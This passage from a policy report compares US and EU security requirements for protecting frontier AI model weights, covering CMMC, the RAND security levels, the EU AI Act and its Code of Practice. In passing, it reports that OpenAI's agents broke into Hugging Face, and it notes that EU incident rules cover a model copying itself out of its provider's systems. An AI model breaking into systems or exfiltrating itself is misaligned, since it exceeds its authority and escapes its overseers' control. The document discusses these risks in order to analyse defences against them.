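Security must be proportional to the national security risk that would arise if someone stole the system or tampered with it. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence and military command. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a comparable level of protection in its text.

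The framework must draw "to the maximum extent feasible" on documents such as the Special Publication 800 series, a set of security guides from NIST, the federal standards institute. The department must also implement it as an extension of its existing frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking contractors' cybersecurity.

The Secretary must consider the requirements' costs and benefits, including how much they would slow AI development. The requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology and the contractor's task, so a company that only stores a model could have fewer duties than the one that trained it. The law does not mention small businesses, and a small firm can get lighter duties for having a less sensitive system but not for its size. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommended that rules against misuse classify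 models by their capabilities.

### How CMMC works

Defence contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (government information that is sensitive but not secret) have had to follow NIST standards since 2017. For years the government mostly relied on contractors' own word that they complied. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* notes that the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. Ten contractors are too few to estimate the violation rate across the industry, but the result gave the department good reason to want outside checks.

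CMMC mainly checks whether contractors meet the security requirements they already have, and adds few of its own. Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025) describes three levels, which depend on the information a contractor handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not public | 17 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
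| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or, for many contracts, a certified outside assessor every three years |
| 3 | High-value controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | The Defense Department, every three years |

The department planned to introduce the programme in four phases. Self-assessments began in November 2025, and outside assessments at Level 2 were due in November 2026. For these, an assessor would read a company's policies and technical records, interview staff and test some of the security measures. Under the plan, Level 3 reviews would have followed in November 2027, and the programme would have applied to all relevant contracts from November 2028.

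### The pause

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the outside assessments. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said that CMMC created "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. But the suspension applies to contractors of every size, so the largest arms manufacturers also avoid them.

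Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* warns contractors that they must still implement all 110 security controls, post their self-assessment scores and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Contractors therefore assess themselves without an outside check, as small companies do under their exemption from US audit rules.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause. *CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, relays a Federal News Network investigation of internal summaries covering 997 responses. As well as complaining about assessors, respondents frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Most of these are costs of meeting the NIST requirements,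 which the pause does not lift.

A reform task force has since outlined several options, including clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of the outside assessments. The department had approved none of them as of late October, according to Hive Systems. The pause was still in force on November 18, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee.

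Many companies are seeking certification anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which 78% of contractors were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. Only 23% of prime contractors, which deal with the department directly, said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. Even so, large customers can keep a standard in use after the government stops enforcing it, and banks or hospitals could do the same with the AI developers that supply them.

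### What has happened to the AI framework

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to extend CMMC to AI. Seven months after the section became law, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's main form of outside verification. It can still write the AI requirements, but for now it has no working system of independent assessors to check compliance.

The law also sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and took years to finalise. The only firm date in section 1513 was June 16, 2026, the deadline for a status update to Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion piece, notes that the date has passed but does not establish whether Congress received the update. No published framework appears to exist yet. A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required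 a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report by August 31.

President Trump has meanwhile given the department other priorities for its AI contracts. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a memorandum he issued in June requires contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify the AI that national security agencies use. These clauses do more to protect the government's access to a model than to prevent theft of its weights.

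Congress may also add to the 2025 law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on September 29. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as creating reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Unlike section 1513, the bill has a size test. To be covered, a company would need to have or seek at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. It would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that had.

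Laboratory A from the earlier example, which spends $4.5 billion over three years, would come under S. 5601 if it sought contracts of that size. Laboratory B, which spends $390 million, would not, unless it built on a bigger company's model. Section 1513 would cover either laboratory if it had any contract to supply the department with AI.

S. 5601 would make covered companies tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights. They would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days and report any acute national security risk within 72 hours. The bill would not set a minimum level of protection. Its main benefit would be that officials could identify suppliers with weak security and refuse to buy from them.

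### Do costs fall with size?

In the 2024 rule that established CMMC, the Defense Department estimated costs separately for small and larger companies. These estimates help test the argument that fixed costs justify exempting small companies, because they separate the cost of proving compliance from the cost of some of the controls.

| Estimated cost | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
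| Outside assessment at Level 2, including three yearly statements of compliance | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |
| Level 3's extra controls, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3's extra controls, each year | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

The cost of an assessment hardly changes with company size. A company with $5 million in yearly revenue would spend about 0.7% of three years' revenue on it, while one with $500 million would spend less than 0.01%. The extra controls at Level 3 cost larger companies about eight times as much as small ones, since larger companies have more computers and staff to protect. The controls still take a larger share of the small company's revenue if the larger company has a hundred times the revenue, but the gap is much smaller than for the assessment.

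These figures are the department's assumptions, not measured costs. CSIS explains that the Level 2 estimate leaves out new systems, security staff and repairs to a deficient network, because contractors were already supposed to have the controls in place. A company that has ignored the rules will therefore pay far more. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that SmartCert, a five-person company, was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the outside assessor and any needed fixes. The Small Business Administration (SBA) puts the total at up to $594,000.

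Most of the cost in the SBA's figure, which supporters of the pause rely on, is for controls that contractors have been required to have since 2017. Suspending outside assessments saves a small company that already complies roughly $100,000, and a non-compliant one saves much more than that only if it continues to break the rules.

A $105,000 assessment would equal about 0.1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Level 3 is a better comparison for a laboratory worried about foreign intelligence services. At the larger company's rate, Level 3's extra controls would cost about $33 million over three years, which is 0.7% of Laboratory A's development spending and 9% of Laboratory B's. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, because a training cluster is so different from an arms supplier's network. But the calculation suggests that strong security could be a serious expense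 for a laboratory like B, even though an assessment would not be.

Governments can also help small firms pay for security instead of exempting them. CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans for the one-off costs, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grant programmes that can cover CMMC costs. This support would help new entrants, which may have to pay for systems and an assessment before they win any defence work, without leaving information held by small contractors less protected. A government that wanted more competition among frontier developers could subsidise model weight security in the same way.

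### Which attackers the standards are meant to stop

RAND's scale, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), starts from the attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
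| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

NIST SP 800-171, which companies already use, lists requirements for keeping government information confidential on a contractor's computers, such as limiting access, encrypting data and keeping logs. It is a general baseline, and NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, for information that skilled, well-funded attackers are likely to pursue. CMMC uses only 24 requirements from that supplement, and only at Level 3.

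ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. The company identifies its own risks, chooses controls to address them, and keeps reviewing both, while an outside auditor checks that the process works. SOC 2 is an independent accountant's report on whether a service company's controls meet general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for other matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also includes tests of how they worked over a period of months. Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop.

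These standards therefore do not convert exactly to RAND's levels. Two laboratories could both hold ISO 27001 certificates, one with defences at SL2 and the other at SL4, because they judged differently who might attack them. A company that fully implemented SP 800-171 would probably stop most attackers at SL2 and some at SL3, but the standard was not designed to stop a state agency that can spend a year on one target. CMMC Level 3 is meant to counter that kind of attacker, though its 24 additional requirements are a small part of what RAND recommends. RAND's researchers thought SL5 would require help from national security agencies, so a small laboratory could not reach it just by spending money.

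Weights also need some protections that general standards do not specify. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and using hardware that keeps weights encrypted while the model runs. Developers can also limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte each, takes up 671 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about nine minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about six days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the developer far longer to notice. All of these standards allow such a limit, but none requires it.

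NIST has begun to adapt its guidance to AI. In August 2025 it published a concept paper proposing several overlays, including one for AI developers. Overlays are versions of NIST's main catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53) tailored to particular uses of AI. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Both are voluntary guidance, so they would bind a developer only if a law or contract adopted them. Section 1513 gives the Pentagon a basis for adopting the overlays in contracts, because it directs the Pentagon to NIST's 800 series.

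### Certified, with the weights exposed

A CMMC certificate covers only the systems within its scope, which depends on where government information is. A commercial model's weights normally belong to the developer and contain no government documents, so they would rarely count as controlled unclassified information under the current rules. A laboratory could put its Pentagon documents on a small separate network and get an accurate Level 2 certificate for that network, while keeping its weights on a poorly guarded training cluster that the assessor never examined.

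This separation is legitimate and often sensible, since it leaves a company with less to protect to the strictest standard. At the November hearing, SmartCert's chief executive, Lyndon Lattie, asked the Pentagon to "aim the bar at the information that matters". For an AI developer, that information includes the model weights, and section 1513 would bring them into scope by naming them. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits can also leave out the weights, because the company proposes which parts of its business the audit covers.

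A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, protects government data that agencies submit to language models or receive from them (Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). Contractors may use existing audits and certificates, or approvals from FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud services, to show that their subcontractors can handle this data. This evidence makes sense for protecting the government's data, but a subcontractor could supply it without an auditor looking at who can copy the model.

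Another weakness is that a CMMC certificate generally lasts three years, during which a developer might train several generations of models and move them to new data centres. Davies told contractors in September that the programme needed to be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Continuous monitoring, which section 1513 calls for, would help, provided someone other than the developer sees the results.

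### The case for building on existing controls

Despite these gaps, writing an AI security rule from scratch would be slower and more expensive than extending existing standards. Most thefts of weights would probably involve ordinary weaknesses, such as a stolen password, an unpatched server or an employee with too much access. SP 800-171 already addresses these, so an AI-specific standard would have to repeat most of its requirements before adding any about weights.

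Trained assessors already exist too, although not enough for the defence industry. By late 2025 CMMC had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS. The SBA says CMMC's costs affect more than 100,000 small businesses. If each of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessor, working alone, would have to complete more than 50 a year. The workload would be lower because many need only Level 1, which doesn't require an outside assessment, but the Government Accountability Office warned that the Pentagon had not shown it had enough assessors.

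Frontier AI would not have this problem, because it has only a handful of developers. It would instead be short of people who understand both network security and how a laboratory trains and runs its models. A government could teach existing assessors how laboratories train and run models more quickly than it could build a new profession.

One audit can also serve several customers. If the Pentagon, a bank and a foreign government each required a separate $100,000 assessment from a small laboratory, the laboratory would save $200,000 if all three accepted the same one. Schellman, which assesses clients under more than 90 frameworks, urges the Pentagon in its *CMMC RFI Response* (2026) to keep CMMC but "cut the duplicate proof". The *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* from the Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, also supports removing duplicated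 documents. Both organisations have a financial interest in the programme's survival, though Schellman could lose some business if there were less duplication.

Customers can share an audit only where their requirements overlap. The Pentagon could accept the laboratory's existing evidence on passwords, logs and backups, and send its own specialists to examine the systems that hold the model weights. That would preserve most of the saving without assuming that a general certificate covers a threat it wasn't designed to address.

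### Describing a standard and having to meet it

The state and federal AI bills make much weaker use of existing standards. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they incorporate them. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which refers to "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". Neither bill names a standard that a developer has to meet.

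How strongly such a description binds a developer depends on its wording. A developer might write that it holds an ISO 27001 certificate for its training cluster and will renew it. Under SB 53, the state could then seek a fine if the developer let the certificate lapse without first changing its framework. Another developer might write that NIST guidance "informs" its approach, which might satisfy the same clause even though almost nothing the developer did could break that promise. Customers and journalists can at least compare the published descriptions, and a developer might be embarrassed to have the weaker one.

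A defence contractor whose contract includes SP 800-171 must meet all 110 requirements, whatever it says in public, and the government can sue if it claims payment while knowingly falling short. In November 2026 the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle such a case, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The Justice Department alleged that for years they had lacked required controls and security plans and had submitted inaccurate self-assessments, but it did not allege that anyone had stolen data. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can violate its framework only by breaking a commitment it chose to make, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

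The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit would do little about vague commitments, because developers can easily keep them. The bill requires auditors to have worked with experts in frontier model safety but does not expressly require cybersecurity expertise. CMMC's assessors have a background in cybersecurity rather than frontier model safety.

The Under Secretary of Commerce could turn the FRONTIER Act's clause into an obligation by requiring, in the bill's minimum rules for frameworks, that large developers meet a named NIST standard for the systems that hold their model weights. The rules could also refer to the Pentagon's AI framework, if it exists by then, so that a developer with both government and commercial customers would have one set of requirements.

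Smaller frontier developers would be unaffected because they don't need a framework. But if one sells a model to the Pentagon, section 1513 could require it to protect that model's weights to a set standard once the department writes the rules.

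## The European Union: lighter duties for small firms and credit for existing standards

The EU's AI Act, like section 1513, does not exempt small companies from securing their models. But it applies to any company that puts a powerful enough general-purpose model on the European market, whether or not the company sells to a government. Small companies get simpler paperwork but have the same duty to protect the model.

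### Who must secure a model

The security duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is a company that offers a model under its own name, and systemic risk is, broadly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), authorities presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing such a risk, and the Commission decides whether the provider has shown this (EY, 2025).

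The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, with or without an alert from its scientific panel. Besides the training data and number of users mentioned earlier, the criteria include how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use, according to *CHAPTER V*, a copy of the rules from the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission could therefore designate a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose developer used about a third of the threshold amount of compute. Of these criteria, the number of users is the closest to a measure of company size, but a small company's model can have millions of users.

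The Commission may change the threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 mentions better algorithms as one reason for a change. The Commission could therefore lower the figure as training becomes more efficient, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

Article 55, as republished by Springlex, requires a provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Laboratories A and B from the earlier example both have models above 10^26 operations, so each would have this duty if it offered its model in Europe. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither has to secure its weights. The European rule is narrower in one respect, because it regulates models on the market. A laboratory that trained a model in California and used it only there, for its own research, would probably fall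 outside the European rule, while SB 53 would cover it.

### The legal definitions of "small"

EU law defines company size in two Commission recommendations, from 2003 and 2025. To qualify for a size category, a company must stay below the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits.

| Category | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
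| Small | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

The first three categories together are small and medium-sized enterprises, or SMEs. A company generally has to count the staff and finances of businesses that control it or that it controls. It also has to count a share of the staff and finances of businesses with a stake of 25% or more. Venture capital firms are an exception, so a company does not usually lose its status by raising ordinary start-up funding. A company loses its status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row.

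Because a company needs to meet only one of the financial limits, a rich laboratory can count as small. Laboratory A, for example, earns only about $7 million a year, so with 200 employees it would be a medium-sized enterprise even if it held billions in the bank. The American revenue tests have the same weakness, but it matters less in Europe because size does not affect whether a company must secure its model.

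### What size changes

Most of the relief for small providers of these models is in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Its introduction states that simplified compliance for SMEs and small mid-caps "should be possible as proportionate", and that such companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but the commitments themselves offer less relief than this suggests.

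| Subject | Larger signatory | SME or small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the AI Office before releasing a model | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
| Monitoring a model after release | Full duty | The same, but the company may ask the AI Office for support |
| Oversight of risk by the board | A specific committee or independent body | One board member may be enough |
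| Executive who monitors risk | Someone who does not also run research or products | At least one executive |
| Internal checks | An internal audit function or equivalent | Periodic assessment by the board |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The last three rows describe one accepted way of organising a company, so a signatory could choose another that suits its structure. The text for small companies omits the rule that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products. A start-up might therefore give the job to its head of research, who may be under pressure to release the model. This would save a salary but weaken an internal check on security.

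Shorter reports could also leave the AI Office with less information about how a small provider guards its weights. But the code allows less detail only where a company's size makes this necessary, so a well-staffed laboratory with low sales would have trouble justifying a short report.

Small signatories get no extra time to report serious incidents. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights or the model copying itself out of the provider's systems, the provider must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike in California, a theft of weights must be reported even if nobody is hurt.

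The Act's rules on fines are tougher on small providers of general-purpose models than on other small companies. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any provider with turnover of €500 million or less. For most other breaches, an SME's maximum is the lower of the two figures. An SME with €40 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.2 million for failing to secure a high-risk system (a category explained below), but up to €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, for failing to secure a general-purpose model. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a minor failure.

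### What the Omnibus extended

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It wrote both size definitions into the Act and gave small mid-caps several benefits that SMEs already had:

- a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems
- quality management in proportion to the company's size
- the lower of the two maximum fines for many breaches, though not for using banned forms of AI

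It also gives SMEs and small mid-caps priority in a test programme that the AI Office may set up. All SMEs without partner or linked companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which was previously open only to micro-enterprises. Small mid-caps may not use the simplified system.

The stated reason is to help companies that outgrow SME status and suddenly face the rules for large ones. The concern is reasonable, since some companies limited their growth to keep an exemption under US audit law. The Omnibus doesn't remove the problem, because a company still loses the benefits when it reaches 750 employees. The Omnibus also requires providers of high-risk systems, whatever their size, to maintain the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance.

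None of this reduces the security duty for general-purpose models. The Omnibus did not change Article 55 or extend the lower maximum fine to model providers. The code had given small mid-caps the same reporting and governance relief as SMEs a year earlier.

### The code's security commitments

Under the code, a provider first writes a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers its defences should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, company insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects. When choosing them, the provider must consider its models' current and likely future capabilities. Hostile governments aren't on the mandatory list, so a provider could leave them out by arguing that none would bother to attack it, though that would be hard to defend for a model near the frontier.

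The provider then has to adopt controls that meet the goal. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, summarises the five groups that the code lists:

- general security
- protection of unreleased weights
- secure interfaces to those weights
- defences against insiders
- checks that the defences work

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these measures include reducing the risk that attackers exploit software flaws and keeping intruders out of the network. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template on the website of the research group METR, gives specific steps for the second group, such as encrypting the model weights.

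A provider may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but it must explain the change to the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues give a company's organisation and digital infrastructure as possible reasons for a substitution. A start-up that rents all its computers might need different controls from a company with its own data centres. Companies of every size have this option, and it does not let small ones accept weaker protection. A provider may also introduce controls in stages as the model becomes more capable, which postpones some of the cost.

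The commitment applies throughout a model's life, including training. If the risk from theft is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it to an acceptable level before continuing development or release. SB 53 does not require this. The provider must also tell the AI Office how its defences compare with international standards or guidance such as RAND's report on model weights, but the code does not require a particular RAND security level.

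The code's security commitment has one large exemption, for any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The commitment for a model ends when the provider publishes its weights or securely deletes them.

This test answers the objection to size exemptions better than a revenue test does, because it depends on whether a thief could get a better model for free. It also helps many small developers, although it doesn't mention them, because a company whose model is less capable than the best open model doesn't have to pay for the listed controls. A laboratory with a more capable model has to protect its weights until a better open model appears.

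The exemption has two weaknesses. First, the commitment itself does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A model could be worse than an open one at coding and general knowledge but much better at biology, and an attacker might want it for that reason. Second, an intruder who secretly alters a model can harm the customers who rely on it, even if a better model is free. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the Commission could still argue that a provider that leaves its model unprotected has broken the law.

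### How a provider proves compliance

Under the Act, a provider can show that its security is adequate in three ways. The strongest is to follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets the presumption of conformity described earlier.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. Until one does, providers may rely on the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the European Union's Omnibus says that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, and Samwald and colleagues write that following their code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

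The last option is for the company to design its own approach. *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires providers that follow neither a code nor a standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta must do this because it has not signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the copyright and transparency duties.

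The code probably saves a small company more, relative to its size, than it saves Meta. Suppose designing an alternative security programme and defending it to the Commission costs €2 million in staff and legal fees. That is 5% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €40 million, but a negligible share of Meta's. A small provider that signs the code still has to pay for the controls, but it doesn't have to work out by itself what the Commission expects.

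Signatories to the code "may be able to rely on" existing international standards to the extent that those standards cover the code's provisions. An ISO 27001 certificate for a training cluster could therefore support a provider's account of its access controls, but the provider would still need evidence on matters the certificate doesn't cover, such as how many copies of the weights exist.

### Credit that applies only to high-risk systems

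The Act defers more to other laws in its separate rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules cover systems used for sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, and systems that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. A frontier model is not automatically a high-risk system, but a company can use one to build a high-risk system.

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
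|---|---|---|
| What brings them under the rules | Tested capability, more than 10^25 operations, or designation | A listed use or a safety role in a regulated product |
| Security duty | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Make the system resistant to attack |
| Relief for small companies | Simpler reports and governance under the code | Simpler documentation and quality management |
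| Maximum fine for an SME's security failure | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same figures, whichever is lower |
| Credit for meeting other EU laws | None in Article 55 | Several forms, described below |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |

How far the AI Act defers to a product's safety law depends on which of two lists that law is on. Medical device law is on the first list, so manufacturers must follow both it and the AI Act, but they can combine the assessments. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where a sector's law already gives equal or better protection. It may then limit the matching AI Act duties if overall protection does not fall.

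Little of the AI Act applies directly to products on the second list, such as aircraft, because sector regulators write most of its requirements into their own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to this list. To prevent a gap, the Commission has to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

The Omnibus also repeats a deemed-compliance rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This makes sense because both laws deal with the security of products that customers use. The rule does not apply to the duty to protect unreleased weights on a developer's own servers, which are a different kind of asset.

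Two other laws regulate organisations rather than products. NIS2 is a general cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy and cloud computing, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and their technology suppliers. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, describes them as "parallel cybersecurity regimes". Banks get some credit under the AI Act, since following financial rules on internal governance satisfies most of the Act's quality management duty for high-risk systems. But Article 55 gives a model provider no credit for complying with NIS2 or DORA. A developer that runs its own cloud service might have to satisfy both NIS2 and the AI Act with the same security team, and would save money only where one control met both.

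### Mistral as a test

Mistral AI, a French developer much smaller than OpenAI or Google, has signed the whole code. *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)*, an anonymous compliance guide, lists Mistral Large 2 among about 25 models worldwide with systemic risk, but does not show its reasoning. The claim is plausible. The model has 123 billion parameters, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Mistral would have passed 10^25 operations if it trained the model on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for a model from the same year.

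Mistral's size category is less clear. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so its balance sheet is probably far above the €129 million limit for small mid-caps. It could still qualify as one if it has fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. The two-year rule also delays any change of status. If Mistral first exceeded the SME limits in 2025, it would remain an SME until the end of its 2026 financial year.

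Whether Mistral counts as an SME or small mid-cap would make little difference to the security of its weights. If it did, it could write a shorter report, give oversight to one board member and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. It would still have to set a security goal, adopt the controls or equivalent ones, and report a theft within five days. If Mistral had outgrown both categories, it would need a fuller report and more formal governance.

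Whether the code's security commitment applies depends less on Mistral's size than on how its models compare with open ones. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and the commitment ends for a model once its weights are published. For a model that Mistral keeps private, the commitment applies only if no open model is more capable. The commitment could therefore apply in full to an excellent private model even if Mistral were a small company, and a mediocre model could be free of it even if Mistral were large.

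California's compute threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, so a developer whose most heavily trained model is Mistral Large 2 would probably have no duties there.

### Startups, campaigners and the Commission

European startups have mostly asked for more time. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of dozens of European companies in an open letter asking the EU to postpone the Act's main obligations for two years. The Omnibus later delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late, but left the rules for general-purpose models in force.

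Smaller companies also have reasons to want strict rules for the developers that supply them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence". It called the timing an "uncomfortable coincidence", because the breach came just before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also reports that researchers and civil-society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve".

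Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This would spare most small companies without the need for a formal exemption, and the Commission could still investigate a small company with a dangerous model. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

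Several smaller developers, including Aleph Alpha and Pleias, have also signed the code. Their signatures are weak evidence that they find its security commitments affordable, because the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says other providers are free to sign it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

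The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It has also opened tools for whistleblowers and complaints (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, 2026), which could alert it to weak security at a small provider that it would not otherwise have examined.

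The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to companies the Commission has not publicly named, including some of the most advanced developers, and asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies must answer and can be fined for giving misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may test a model itself.

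By October 11, the Commission was reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had answered questions about safety and security. Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to copyright and training data, so it is unclear how many companies had to explain their security. The requests do not mean any company has broken the law, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a breach of the security duty by early December.

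The Commission plans to supplement what companies tell it with its own testing. In September it was building secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Like CAISI's tests, the Commission's tests will reveal little about how well a provider protects its weights.

The rules become enforceable later for models already on the market, in August 2027, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from Portugal's trade agency. Mistral therefore has until then to bring Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, into compliance, and OpenAI has the same deadline for GPT-4.

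## Cyber incident reporting: size limits with exceptions, and equivalent reports

A pending American rule on cyber incidents combines a size exemption with deference to reporting requirements at other federal agencies. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), organisations that run essential services such as power, water and banking will have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA plans to exempt most small organisations, but not those that provide certain critical services. An organisation that already reports to another federal agency might not have to report to CISA as well. CIRCIA covers only incident reporting and does not set rules for protecting networks.

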